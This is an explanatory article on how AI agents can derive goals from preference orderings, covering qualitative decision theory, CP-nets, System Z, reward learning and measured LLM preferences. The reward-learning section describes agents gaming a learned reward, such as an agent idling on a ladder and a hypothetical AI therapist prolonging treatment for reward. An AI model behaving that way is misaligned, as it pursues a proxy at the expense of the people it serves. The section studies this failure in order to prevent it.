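# Deriving an AI agent's goals from preferences over worlds: the steps, the assumptions and the failures

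## What a planning agent is given and what it must work out

In artificial intelligence, a planning agent is a program or robot that works out a course of action before it acts, by predicting what its actions would bring about. It needs a goal, which a person usually supplies. An agent can also derive its goal from a ranking of the ways things could turn out, together with what it believes about its circumstances and what it is able to change. Researchers worked out much of the formal theory in the early 1990s as part of qualitative decision theory, which uses comparisons ("this outcome is better than that one", "this is what normally happens") where standard decision theory uses numbers.

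### Worlds, preferences, beliefs and goals

A proposition is a statement that is either true or false, such as "part A is at location L by 5 pm". A world is one complete way things could be. To describe one, a designer lists the propositions that matter and says which of them are true in it. Two propositions give four worlds, and ten give 1,024. If the list leaves out the cost of the trip, two deliveries that differ only in cost count as the same world. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, therefore require the description to distinguish every consequence that the agent cares about and that its actions might affect, which is hard for any designer to achieve.

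A preference ordering ranks the worlds from most to least preferred, with ties allowed, but does not specify how much better one world is than another. The ordering usually belongs to someone other than the agent. A delivery robot, for example, is supposed to act on the wishes of its user or designer. Beliefs are the statements that the agent treats as true of the actual world, either because it has observed them or because it expects them to hold as they normally do. An action makes one or more propositions true or false, and a plan is a sequence of actions. A goal is a proposition that the agent is to make true. Equivalently, a goal is the set of worlds in which that proposition holds, and the agent achieves it when the actual world is in that set.

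A small example from Craig Boutilier's technical report *Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation* (1994) shows how these pieces fit together. The report sets out a logic for deriving goals and overlaps with his conference paper *Toward a Logic for Qualitative Decision Theory* (1994). In the example, a robot has to bring parts A and B to location L by 5 pm. Boutilier does not rank the outcomes, so suppose there are two possible customers. A repair shop can start work as soon as part A arrives. An assembly line can do nothing with one part alone, and its staff would have to carry a stray part back to the stockroom.

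| World | A at L by 5 pm | B at L by 5 pm | Goal "A and B at L by 5 pm" met? | Repair shop's ranking | Assembly line's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts arrive | yes | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Only A arrives | yes | no | no | 2 | 3 (tied) |
| Only B arrives | no | yes | no | 3 | 3 (tied) |
| Neither arrives | no | no | no | 4 | 2 |

### The classical planner and the missing part

A classical planner receives a description of the current situation, a goal state, and a list of the available actions, with the conditions each action requires and the changes it makes. Whoever wrote the goal has already decided what is worth wanting, so the planner only has to work out how to achieve it. Suppose the robot is at L, parts A and B are in the stockroom, and the goal is to have both parts at L. The robot must be holding a part to put it down at L, and it must be in the stockroom to pick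 one up. The planner tries sequences of actions until it finds one that ends in a world where the goal holds: go to the stockroom, pick up A, pick up B, return to L, put both down.

If part B is missing, no sequence of actions ends with both parts at L, so the planner reports failure and the robot does nothing, even though part A is on the shelf. This happens because a goal, as Wellman and Doyle point out, only divides the possible states into those that satisfy it and those that do not, and so offers "no guidance whatever" when no plan can reach a state that satisfies it. The table therefore marks all three worlds that miss the goal with the same "no".

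The goal "A and B at L by 5 pm" is compatible with several fallbacks if the robot can't deliver both parts on time. Boutilier grants that people often want the robot to deliver as much as it can, as close to 5 pm as it can, but he lists others that may suit the user better, such as bringing substitute parts C and D or waiting until next week. The repair shop and the assembly line would both give the robot the same goal, but a rule of delivering whatever is available would give the repair shop its second choice and the assembly line its worst outcome. Some later planners reduce the problem by letting the user attach a penalty to each unmet goal (a soft goal), but someone still has to work out the penalties.

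An agent given only a goal can also choose badly when it is able to reach that goal. Wellman and Doyle use the planning textbooks' example of a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. Outcomes in which the monkey has bananas differ in how long it took to get them, how many there are, how good they are, and whether the monkey slipped on a peel along the way. Many of these outcomes are worse for the monkey than many outcomes without bananas. A planner that considers only the goal cannot tell the better outcomes with bananas from the worse ones, and an analyst who measures success by the goal will find nothing wrong with the monkey's choices.

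Goals are still useful. Wellman and Doyle hold that preferences over results are fundamental and that goals are a convenient approximation to them. A goal provides a yes-or-no test that takes little computation and that a search program can use to determine when to stop. Adopting a goal also involves some commitment to pursuing it, which ranking worlds does not. It therefore makes sense to keep the planner and its goals but change where the goals come from.

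### Deriving the goal

Boutilier replaces the division of worlds into acceptable and unacceptable with a full preference ordering. The worlds at the top correspond to the goal states of classical planning. When the agent cannot reach them, it aims for the best worlds it can reach.

In the delivery case, the robot believes that part B is missing and that it can do nothing about this before 5 pm. It therefore rules out the two worlds in which B arrives, leaving "only A arrives" and "neither arrives". The repair shop ranks "only A arrives" higher, so the derived goal is to get A to L. The assembly line ranks "neither arrives" higher, so the derived goal is to leave A where it is. If B turns up at 4 pm, the two discarded worlds become possible again, and the goal for both customers returns to delivering the pair, even though their preferences never changed.

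The robot's abilities matter as much as its beliefs here. If it could order a replacement for B by courier, it could change the present fact that B is absent, so ruling out the worlds in which B arrives would be a mistake. An agent that treats everything it knows as unchangeable will give up on outcomes it could have achieved.

Goals can also change when nothing stands in the way of achieving them. In another of Boutilier's examples, a supplier generally prefers to deliver parts within 24 hours, but not to a customer whose account is past due, unless that customer is important enough. A supplier with a fixed goal of delivery within 24 hours would have to rewrite it for each such customer. A supplier with a preference ordering instead finds the best worlds in which this customer's account is past due and takes its goal from those. Boutilier's theory covers one decision at a time, although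 the chosen action may be a compound one with many steps. He describes the theory as a foundation for longer problems.

### Why not use numbers?

Standard decision theory already has a way to choose under uncertainty. It gives every outcome a number, the utility, that measures how good the outcome is. For each action it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the probability that the action leads to it, and adds up the results:

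EU(action) = Σ Pr(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose the repair shop values both parts at 100, A alone at 60 and nothing at 0. The robot can leave now with A, or wait for B, which has a 50% chance of turning up. If B doesn't turn up, it will be too late to deliver anything. Waiting has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 and leaving now has 60, so the robot should leave. If A alone were worth only 40, it should wait. The ranking of the three outcomes is the same in both cases, so the ranking alone doesn't determine what the robot should do. An agent without numerical utilities needs some other rule for choosing when the facts are uncertain.

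Utilities are hard to obtain. An analyst can elicit one by asking about gambles: "What chance of receiving both parts, with nothing otherwise, would be exactly as good to you as receiving A for certain?" If the answer is 60%, A alone is worth 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. Boutilier objects that the user must either specify everything in advance or stay available to answer questions as they come up. Even in the best case, he argues, there are at least as many questions as worlds, and twenty propositions already give more than a million worlds. The user also doesn't know, or is unsure of, the answers to many of the questions. He accepts that the method has its place in fields such as medical decision making, where analysts have reason to go to the trouble, but a person sending a robot for coffee has no such reason.

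A ranking of a million worlds would also be impossible to write out, which weakens the case for using rankings instead of numbers. Boutilier addresses this by letting the user state a handful of preferences and having the agent assume that the user holds no others. This makes the qualitative approach workable, but it is a large assumption. When each action leads to one known world, the approach loses nothing by leaving out the numbers because, as Wellman and Doyle note, a ranking of outcomes is then already a ranking of plans.

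### Where a language-model agent gets its goals

In a present-day language-model agent, a model trained on large amounts of text chooses actions such as searching the web or editing files. Some of its goals come from training. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) sets out the values the company intends for its Claude models, and according to Fortune (2026) the model uses these principles during training to critique and revise its own responses. Its other goals come from the product developer's instructions and the user's request while the system is running. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's description of intended behaviour, ranks these sources by authority and permits the model to pursue only goals "entailed by applicable instructions". It also tells the model to consider what the people involved plausibly want but have not said. The model is not given an ordering of worlds,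 so it must judge which outcomes the user would prefer, what is true of the situation and what its tools can change, and then choose a goal. In that sense it performs the same derivation as Boutilier's robot, but it does not write the derivation down, so nobody can check the steps as they could with an explicit ordering.

One example in the Model Spec comes close to a written derivation. A user asks for a business trip to London from March 15 to 18, with flights from San Francisco and a hotel near Canary Wharf, all booked through a saved travel account. In the reply that OpenAI marks as correct, the assistant assumes that the user prefers non-stop flights, proposes a $4,000 budget and asks for confirmation before booking anything. The user mentioned neither the non-stop flights nor the budget, and listing them gives the user a chance to correct them. The example shows how OpenAI wants its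 models to behave, but OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) concedes that its production models do not yet fully match the document, and that an assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation". OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec; the main changes listed for August 18 in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern teenagers, false premises and clarity about the model's capabilities and limits.

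### The steps in order

Written out in full, the derivation runs as follows.

1. Obtain a preference ordering over worlds, either from statements in a suitable language or by learning it from people.
2. Collect what the agent knows and add what it would normally expect given that knowledge. Together these make up its default closure.
3. Decide which of these beliefs to hold fixed, on the assumption that the agent's choice of goal or action will not change them.
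4. Separate what the agent can change from what it cannot, and keep only the facts it cannot change as constraints.
5. Find the most preferred worlds that satisfy the constraints. A proposition that is true in all of them, and that the agent can make true or false, is a goal. If a relevant fact is unknown, the agent also needs a rule for choosing without it.
6. Pass the goal to a planner. If the planner finds no way to reach it, add that to the agent's beliefs and derive a new goal.

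## Stating preferences over worlds

Just 20 yes-or-no propositions give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 worlds, too many for anyone to rank one by one. Users therefore have to state general preferences, each of which constrains the order of many worlds, and leave the agent to fill in the rest. But everyday sentences such as "I prefer that part A arrives" have several possible meanings, and the agent's goal can depend on which one it adopts.

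### Conditional preferences

Boutilier builds his logic on the conditional preference, which he writes I(B|A) and reads as "ideally B, given A". It holds when B is true in every one of the most preferred worlds where A is true. If min(A) stands for those worlds, then:

I(B|A) holds if and only if B is true in every world in min(A).

The definition doesn't constrain the other A-worlds, so some with B may be worse than some without it. An unconditional preference, I(B), means that B is true in the best of all worlds.

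Suppose a user prefers coffee, but prefers tea if the coffee will be delayed, and wants coffee after all if the delay comes late at night. In symbols these are I(coffee), I(tea | delay) and I(coffee | delay and late). As ordinary "if … then" rules they would clash, because a delay late at night would call for both drinks. As conditional preferences they are compatible, because each one concerns the best worlds of a different set. If the robot always brings exactly one drink, this ranking satisfies all three:

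| Rank | Worlds |
|---|---|
| 1 | No delay, coffee (at any hour) |
| 2 | No delay, tea (at any hour); delay, not late, tea |
| 3 | Delay, coffee (at any hour) |
| 4 | Delay, late, tea |

If the agent knows only that there is a delay, the best world consistent with this is in rank 2 and has tea. If it then learns that the hour is late, the best remaining world is in rank 3 and has coffee. The user never has to withdraw the general preference.

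Exceptions of this kind imply preferences that the user did not state. In the best worlds with a delay, the robot brings tea. If one of those worlds were late at night, it would also be among the best worlds with a late delay, where the robot always brings coffee instead. So the three statements together imply that, given a delay, the user would rather it did not come late at night. They also imply that the user would ideally have no delay at all. Both conclusions are plausible for coffee, but in general an agent should check such implications with the user, particularly because people's stated preferences often include their expectations about what will happen.

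### Strict preferences

A strict preference for C ranks every world with C above every world without it, whatever else is true in those worlds. Boutilier's example is a customer whose deliveries must be on time. The agent will avoid a late delivery if it can, but the ranking must still order the worlds with a late delivery, because after a breakdown those may be the only worlds the agent can reach.

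A user can't hold many strict preferences at once. Suppose a haulage company has a strict preference for punctual delivery and another for keeping to the speed limit. The first ranks "on time but speeding" above "late but within the limit" and the second ranks them the other way round, so no single ranking can satisfy both.

Allowing ties removes the contradiction but leaves the ranking almost useless. In *A Logic of Relative Desire*, Doyle, Shoham and Wellman (1991) consider an agent with several independent desires, where every world that satisfies a desire is at least as good as every world that does not. They prove that the agent can distinguish at most three grades of world: those that satisfy all the desires, those that satisfy some, and those that satisfy none. A world that satisfies nine desires out of ten therefore ties with a world that satisfies one. The haulage company can avoid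 this by giving the speed limit priority, keeping it as a strict preference and comparing punctuality only between worlds that are alike in whether the limit is obeyed.

### All else being equal

Most spoken preferences apply only when other things are roughly equal. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011; first published in 2004) takes an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife that a round table would be better than a square one. He meant better than a square table of much the same height, wood, finish and price, not that any round table is better than any square one.

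Wellman and Doyle use this idea to define a goal. A proposition p is a goal if any world where p is true is at least as good as the otherwise identical world where p is false.

The two customers from the delivery example show how the readings differ. Each most prefers to receive both parts, so "ideally, A arrives" is true of both customers. "A arrives, all else being equal" is true of the repair shop but not of the assembly line, which would rather receive nothing than A alone. The repair shop even has a strict preference for A, since it ranks both worlds with A above both worlds without A. It has no strict preference for B, because it ranks A alone above B alone.

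Boutilier objects that the all-else-equal reading is too strong. It requires achieving the goal to improve matters in every circumstance, and he thinks few real preferences meet that condition. The preference for A in the assembly-line example fails to meet it. His own conditional preferences imply an improvement only if everything else is normal, which makes them easier to assert truthfully but less informative. For example, the robot can't infer from "ideally, A arrives" what to do with A when B is missing.

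The all-else-equal reading also depends on which propositions describe the world. Wellman and Doyle imagine someone who prefers to wear a raincoat when out in the rain and prefers not to otherwise. If "I am wearing a raincoat" and "I am out in the rain" are separate propositions, wearing the raincoat is not a goal, because it makes things worse in dry weather. But the designer could replace the proposition about rain with two others, "raincoat and not in the rain" and "no raincoat and not in the rain". Putting on a raincoat in dry weather would then change both of these, so holding everything else fixed would exclude that comparison. Only comparisons made in the rain would remain, and wearing a raincoat would become a goal, although the person's preferences had not changed. Wellman and Doyle suggest, as one remedy, stating the more basic goal, "I am dry".

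### CP-nets

A CP-net (conditional preference network) is a diagram of all-else-equal preferences. Each node is a feature of the world, with arrows from its parents, which are the features that affect the user's preferences over its values. A table at each node ranks that feature's values for every combination of the parents' values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* entry describes CP-nets as a well-known language that balances expressive power with computational efficiency.

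Boutilier and colleagues give the example of a dinner with three features: main course, soup and wine. The diner prefers meat to fish as the main course. With meat, the diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup. With a fish main course it is the other way round, because the diner does not want fish twice. White wine is better with fish soup, and red with vegetable soup. The net is a chain, main course → soup → wine, and its five statements almost completely rank the eight possible dinners:

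| Place | Main course | Soup | Wine | Preferences broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | meat | fish | white | none |
| 2 | meat | fish | red | wine |
| 3 | meat | vegetable | red | soup |
| 4 or 5 | meat | vegetable | white | soup, wine |
| 4 or 5 | fish | vegetable | red | main course |
| 6 | fish | vegetable | white | main course, wine |
| 7 | fish | fish | white | main course, soup |
| 8 | fish | fish | red | main course, soup, wine |

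One dinner ranks above another if it can be reached from the other by changing one item at a time, with each change an improvement according to the tables. From fish, vegetable soup and red wine, the only improvement is to change the main course to meat, which leads to the dinner in third place. From meat, vegetable soup and white wine, the diner can improve the wine or the soup, and either change leads to a dinner in the top three. No series of improvements connects the two dinners in the middle, so the net does not rank one above the other. Breaking a preference about a parent is worse than breaking one about its child, but the net does not determine whether it is worse than breaking two preferences lower down.

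This gap often does no harm, because finding the best world under fixed facts is easy. The agent works from parents to children, leaves the fixed features alone, and gives each other feature its best value given its parents' values. If the kitchen has only vegetable soup, the agent picks meat, accepts the soup and picks red wine. The time needed grows in proportion to the number of features. Boutilier and colleagues describe a program for displaying medical records that works this way. Following the physician's preferences, the program initially hides the CT image and shows the X-ray with its segments marked. When a viewer zooms in on part of the CT image, the program treats that choice as fixed, recalculates, and shows the plain X-ray instead.

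Difficulties arise when the facts rule out combinations of values but leave the individual features open. If only the two unranked dinners are available, the agent can conclude that the soup will be vegetable, but it has no basis for choosing a main course. Comparing two arbitrary worlds is also much harder than finding the best one. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) notes that this comparison is NP-hard even for nets without loops. Every known method can therefore become too slow to use on large nets.

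### When numbers are worth their cost

Numerical utilities would settle the order of the two unranked dinners. Suppose the diner assigns a penalty to each broken preference. Any penalties fit the net as long as the one for the main course is larger than the one for the soup, and the one for the soup is larger than the one for the wine. With penalties of 5, 3 and 1, the meat dinner's total is 3 + 1 = 4 and the fish dinner's is 5, so the meat dinner is better. With penalties of 5, 4 and 2, the meat dinner's total is 6 and the fish dinner's is still 5, so the fish dinner is better.

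For a single gap like this, it is easier to ask the diner which of the two dinners sounds better. Assigning numbers is worth the effort when the agent faces many such trade-offs, or must weigh a good outcome against the chance of a bad one. A CP-net can't help with the second problem, because Boutilier and colleagues deliberately leave out risk and assume that each action has one known outcome.

Numerical utilities are also easier to specify in some domains than in others. If each feature contributes a fixed amount to the total, 20 propositions need only 20 weights instead of a million utilities. Engineers often make this assumption in design work. It suits features that are already numerical, such as cost, but not the dinner, where the value of white wine depends on the soup.

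Pearl (1993) takes a middle course in *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory*. He uses rough orders of magnitude for both likelihood and utility, so that an agent can calculate expected utilities approximately. Boutilier grants that this supports stronger conclusions than his own logic, but points out that the user must supply more information.

### Filling in what the user left out

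Any conditional preference can have exceptions, so an agent that relies only on what logically follows from the user's statements is soon unable to derive goals. Boutilier illustrates this with a robot that handles machine parts. The user has told it only that if a part is blemished, it should ideally be painted. The robot finds a blemished part and derives the goal of painting it. Then it learns that the part is going to a particular warehouse. The goal no longer follows, because an exception for parts going there would be consistent with what the user has said.

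A second problem is that the robot has to move a piece of equipment to location D, E or F to paint the part. It cannot prove that the user would accept any of the three, so it does nothing.

The robot needs an assumption about preferences the user hasn't stated. Boutilier takes one from System Z, a method that Judea Pearl devised for reasoning about what is normally true. Applied to preferences, System Z ranks every world as high as the user's statements allow. A blemished part gives twelve possible worlds, because the part is either painted or not, it either goes to that warehouse or doesn't, and the equipment ends up in one of three places. System Z puts the six worlds with a painted part at the top and the other six one step below. The robot therefore paints the part wherever the part is going, and it can move the equipment to any of the three places.

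Boutilier calls this the assumption of "only preferring", meaning that the user has no preferences beyond those the agent can derive. The agent therefore treats the user as indifferent to everything else, which can cause harm when the user leaves a preference out. For example, if location F is in front of a fire exit and the user hasn't mentioned keeping the exit clear, the robot has no reason to avoid F.

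When there are several statements, System Z uses a three-step procedure to determine which are more serious to break. A world breaks the statement I(B|A) if A is true and B is false in that world.

1. Find every statement I(B|A) for which some world makes both A and B true and breaks no statement in the set. These statements form level 1.
2. Set them aside and repeat the test on the remaining statements to form level 2, and so on until none are left.
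3. Put the worlds that break nothing in rank 1. Put every other world one rank below the level of the highest-level statement it breaks, so that breaking a level 1 statement leads to rank 2.

In the coffee example, I(coffee) is at level 1, because a world with coffee and no delay breaks nothing. I(tea | delay) is at level 2, because any world with a delay and tea breaks I(coffee). The exception for late at night is at level 3 for a similar reason. More specific statements are thus at higher levels, and breaking them counts more against a world. This gives the ranking in the coffee table above.

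System Z ranks a world only by the highest-level statement it breaks, which can be a problem when a user has two independent preferences. Suppose the user says "ideally, A arrives" and "ideally, B arrives". Both statements are at level 1, so System Z puts every world that breaks one or both of them in rank 2. If B is missing, "only A arrives" ties with "neither arrives", and the robot has no reason to deliver A. Boutilier acknowledges the problem and points to variants that count how many statements a world breaks. Counting would make the robot deliver A, which suits the repair shop but not the assembly line. For the assembly line, the user can add "if B does not arrive, ideally A does not either" and the same statement with A and B swapped. Both additions are at level 2, and plain System Z then reproduces the assembly line's ranking exactly.

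### Preference or indifference?

*Qualitative Decision Theory* (Tan and Pearl, 1994) describes a system in which users attach degrees to their desires and specific desires override general ones. According to Boutilier, an earlier version of the system completes a user's preferences by a different rule from System Z's, treating worlds as closer to indifferent unless a statement requires otherwise. System Z ranks worlds closer to the top of the preference ordering.

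Boutilier has two replies. The first is that his framework cannot express the rule, because a ranking has no neutral point, only better and worse. This objection is weak against Tan and Pearl, whose degrees of desire give them more than a ranking. The second reply applies even if the rule can be made to work. The user's statement about blemished parts already limits the best worlds to those where the part is painted, and System Z admits all of them. Any rule that gives a different result must exclude some of these worlds. If it excludes those where the equipment is at D, the robot has to avoid D as well as paint the part, although the user never asked for that.

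This second reply is logically sound, but whether the extra restriction is a mistake depends on why the user said nothing about D. The user may not care where the equipment goes, or may have assumed that nobody would leave it in front of a fire exit. Neither System Z nor an agent that assumes indifference can distinguish these cases. System Z at least lets the robot act and makes the assumption behind the action easy to state.

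### Checking a set of statements

The System Z procedure also detects contradictions. If statements remain in some round and none passes the test, no ranking satisfies them all. This catches conflicts that are hard to see by comparing statements in pairs. Suppose the coffee drinker says "ideally, coffee", "if there is a delay, ideally tea" and, because a delay means a longer break, "ideally, a delay". Any two of these are compatible, but all three together are not, because the last two imply that the best worlds have tea.

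Boutilier and colleagues prove that a CP-net without loops is never contradictory, provided that every table gives a definite order. A net with loops may be contradictory. Suppose the diner prefers white wine if the soup is fish and red if it is vegetable, but also prefers vegetable soup if the wine is white and fish soup if it is red. Each of the four combinations is then worse than another, so repeatedly switching to a better one leads back to the first.

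Statements of indifference need particular care. Suppose someone says, "I don't mind whether the main course is meat or fish, as long as I don't get fish twice." The designer enters this as indifference about the main course, with a preference for fish soup if the main course is meat and vegetable soup if it is fish. All else being equal, the indifference makes the two meals with fish soup equally good, and likewise the two meals with vegetable soup. But the soup preferences make fish soup better than vegetable soup with meat and worse with fish, so no ranking satisfies the net. The designer can repair it by treating main course and soup as one feature with four values.

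An incomplete set of statements is harder to recognize, because System Z produces a full ranking from any consistent set. One check is to derive the goal twice, first using only what holds in every ranking that fits the statements, then using the completed ranking. Any difference comes from the agent's assumption that the user has no other preferences. If the robot knows only that a part is blemished, both derivations give the goal of painting it. Only the second allows the robot to move the equipment to D, E or F, so it should ask about the locations before it starts.

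## Learning preferences from people whose statements contain beliefs

When people say what they want, they usually take for granted what they expect to happen. An agent that treats such a statement as a pure preference copies the speaker's expectation into its ranking of worlds and keeps acting on that expectation after it turns out to be wrong. The same problem arises when a program learns preferences from people's choices instead of their words.

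### Ideal and expected preferences

Boutilier imagines someone who tells a robot, "I want my umbrella if it's raining." The same person doesn't want an umbrella when driving to work, and would rather drive than walk in the rain. With R for rain, U for having the umbrella and D for driving, a literal-minded robot would record these remarks as:

- I(U | R)
- I(not U | R and D)
- I(D | R)

No ranking of worlds satisfies all three statements. According to the last one, the person drives in the best rainy worlds, so those are also the best worlds with both rain and driving. By the second statement, they contain no umbrella, but the first requires one in all of them. A robot given only the first two statements would find no contradiction, but it would have to conclude that this person would ideally walk to work in the rain.

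Boutilier's explanation is that the person usually can't drive. The request for an umbrella is about a normal rainy day, when the person walks, so its full meaning is I(U | R and not D). This is compatible with the other two statements. The table compares this person with someone who likes walking in the rain.

| Outcome on a rainy day | Likes walking in the rain | Would rather drive, but usually can't |
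|---|---|---|
| Walk with umbrella | 1 | 2 |
| Drive without umbrella | 2 | 1 |
| Drive with umbrella | 3 | 3 |
| Walk without umbrella | 4 | 4 |

Both people would ask for an umbrella in the same words, and on most days the robot should bring one to either of them. If a car becomes available, the first person will still walk and need the umbrella, while the second will drive and not want it.

An ideal preference concerns the best worlds in which its condition holds. An expected preference concerns the best worlds in which the condition holds and so does anything that normally accompanies it and that the agent cannot change. Here the condition is rain, and the agent normally has no car when it rains.

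The robot can also use known preferences to infer beliefs. If it knows that the person prefers to drive in the rain and doesn't want an umbrella in the car, it can infer from the request that the person doesn't normally drive when it rains. But it has to know that the request is an expected preference, which the wording doesn't show. The simplest remedy is for the robot to ask, "Even if you get a lift?"

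### Learning a reward function from comparisons

Many AI systems learn what people want from their choices. The result is a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each state the agent can be in (or to each action). Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, describes the common method, which Paul Christiano and colleagues popularized in 2017:

1. A person compares two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one.
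2. The learning program assumes that a clip's score is the sum of the rewards of the states in it, and that the person usually picks the higher score.
3. The program adjusts the rewards until they make the recorded choices as probable as possible.
4. A second program trains the agent to collect as much of the learned reward as it can.

The assumption in step 2 has an exact form. If h and h′ are the two clips,

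P(person picks h) = σ(score of h − score of h′), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Clips with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being picked, and a lead of 2 points raises the chance to 88%.

This assumes that people judge only what happens within the clip. Van Roy gives the example of a robot on a grid with treasure in one corner. Reaching the treasure is worth 1 and every other square is worth 0, so the formula predicts that people will be indifferent between any two clips that end before the robot reaches it. But people will prefer the clip in which the robot moves towards the treasure, because they expect it to arrive. The program can fit these choices only by assigning reward to the squares along the way, so the viewers' forecast becomes part of the reward function.

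*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an everyday example of the same ambiguity. Alice's AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream, but cannot tell from this choice whether she likes vegetables. If she enjoys them, they are a terminal goal, something she wants for its own sake, and the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them but thinks they are healthy, they are an instrumental goal, a means to something else, and the assistant would help her more by finding a healthier ice cream.

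### How a slight confusion of means and ends can reverse the result

Rewarding an agent for the steps towards a goal can lead to the worst possible behaviour, even though a person would want the agent to take those steps. Marklund and colleagues show this by constructing an environment with three states.

The agent starts in the "common state", where the reward is 0. In each time step it can stay or try to move. A move from the common state succeeds with a small probability ε and takes the agent to the "instrumental goal", where the reward is −1. Moving from there always takes it to the "terminal goal", which has a large reward, M. The agent then returns to the common state. The person wants the highest average reward per step, so the agent should always move. The worst it can do is reach the instrumental goal and stay there, which gives a reward of −1 per step.

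Suppose ε is 1/100 and M is 200. One round trip takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them spent waiting in the common state, and earns 200 − 1 = 199, or 1.95 per step.

Rewards are different from values. The value of a state depends on everything the agent can expect to earn from there onwards if it acts well. An agent at the instrumental goal has finished the long wait and is one step from a reward of 200, so the state has a high value even though being in it costs 1. Marklund and colleagues say that a learned reward "conflates" the two when, apart from a change of scale or a constant, it equals

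(1 − β) × true reward + β × value.

The number β, between 0 and 1, is the degree of conflation. With a β of 5%, and values measured relative to the common state, the example gives:

| State | True reward | Value | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 195.1 | 8.8 |
| Terminal goal | 200 | 198.0 | 199.9 |

The terminal goal still has by far the highest learned reward. But an agent that always moves averages a learned reward of only (8.8 + 199.9) / 102 = 2.05 per step, whereas one that stops at the instrumental goal gets 8.8 per step. An agent trained on the learned reward will therefore stop there and earn a true reward of −1 per step forever. With these numbers, any β above about 1.5% has this effect. Marklund and colleagues prove that in this environment any fixed degree of conflation, however small, leads to the worst outcome if M is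 large enough and ε small enough.

They also show that the common method of reward learning can produce total conflation. Suppose people compare single moves from the same starting state and take the future into account when they choose. The starting state contributes equally to both clips and cancels out, so the choices depend only on the values of the states where the clips end. The learning program treats these values as rewards. With unlimited data, it learns the value function up to a constant. In the three-state example with ε at 1/100, this leads to the worst outcome for any M above about 1.01. With longer clips, the program learns a mixture of reward and value.

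The agent is so sensitive to conflation in this environment because it cannot often visit the states with high reward, and it can spend as much time as it likes in other states that have high value but below-average reward.

The video game *Montezuma's Revenge* has both features, since the player has to get past a ladder to reach a key. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and colleagues in which an agent trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there. They describe similar behaviour in another game, *Private Eye*, where the agent kept moving left and right below a window instead of jumping up to catch the suspect hiding there. They also discuss hypothetical cases, such as an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that learns from transcripts that it is good when a patient resists a compulsion for one minute. A cured patient stops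 coming, so the therapist would collect more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise than by building up to a cure. The company would probably notice and correct this fault, but the therapist might then pursue a different instrumental goal.

This evidence doesn't show how common the problem is. The theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition to be too strict for real settings. Not every reward for progress causes harm. As they note, Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 how to add rewards for intermediate steps without changing which policies are better. In the simplest case, the agent loses as much for moving back as it gained for moving forward, so it gains nothing by going round in circles.

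Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a remedy that resembles Boutilier's distinction. The program scores each clip by its rewards plus the value of its final state, and learns the reward function and the value function separately. This requires suitable data. If people only compare single moves from the same starting state, the rewards cancel out, so the choices provide no direct information about them. Marklund and colleagues also warn that a perfect separation may be too difficult, and prove that a small error can be enough to cause the problem.

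*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) tests a model that separately infers simulated agents' beliefs and desires from how they move among 24 places. Removing the desires made the model's predictions of the agents' destinations much worse, while removing the beliefs made almost no difference. But the agents believed at most five of the places to be closed, so their beliefs rarely affected where they went. The test also measured prediction, and a program can correctly predict that Alice will buy vegetables without inferring whether she likes them.

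### The preferences that language models already have

A trained language model has no written ranking of worlds, but researchers can try to reconstruct one from its choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, collected 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They presented these in pairs to 23 models and asked which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer. It had to answer A or B. They asked repeatedly and in both orders, to find out how often the model chose each option, and then fitted a utility to every outcome. In the fitted formula each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a spread s(x), and

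P(model picks x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(s(x)² + s(y)²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal averages give 50%, and a gap as large as the square root gives 84%.

The larger the model, the better this formula fitted its choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their own highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

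These utilities contain beliefs too. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios in which two starting situations lead to a good or a bad outcome with different probabilities. The larger the model, the more closely its utilities for the starting situations matched what the probabilities and outcomes implied. The match disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. At least some of the measured preferences are therefore what Boutilier calls expected preferences, which rank situations by what they would probably lead to. The wording of the main question encourages such rankings, because it is about the state of the world that an observation implies.

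The most widely discussed results are the exchange rates between lives in different countries. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of saving N lives with the curve a × ln(N) + b, then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American lives. Such ratios can exaggerate a weak tendency. If two countries have the same a, the ratio is e raised to the power (difference in b) / a. A difference of 0.5 in b gives a ratio of 1.65 when a is 1, but about 12 when a is 0.2. An a that low would mean that the utility hardly depends on how many people are saved.

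Critics have focused on the forced choice. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), GPT-4o ranked countries when it had to take a side but valued all lives equally when it could give a neutral answer. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer neutrally when stating their preferences, and they did so between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. Some models also favour whichever option comes first. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), the small Llama 3.2 3B always favoured the first option, while GPT-4o showed little or no such bias.

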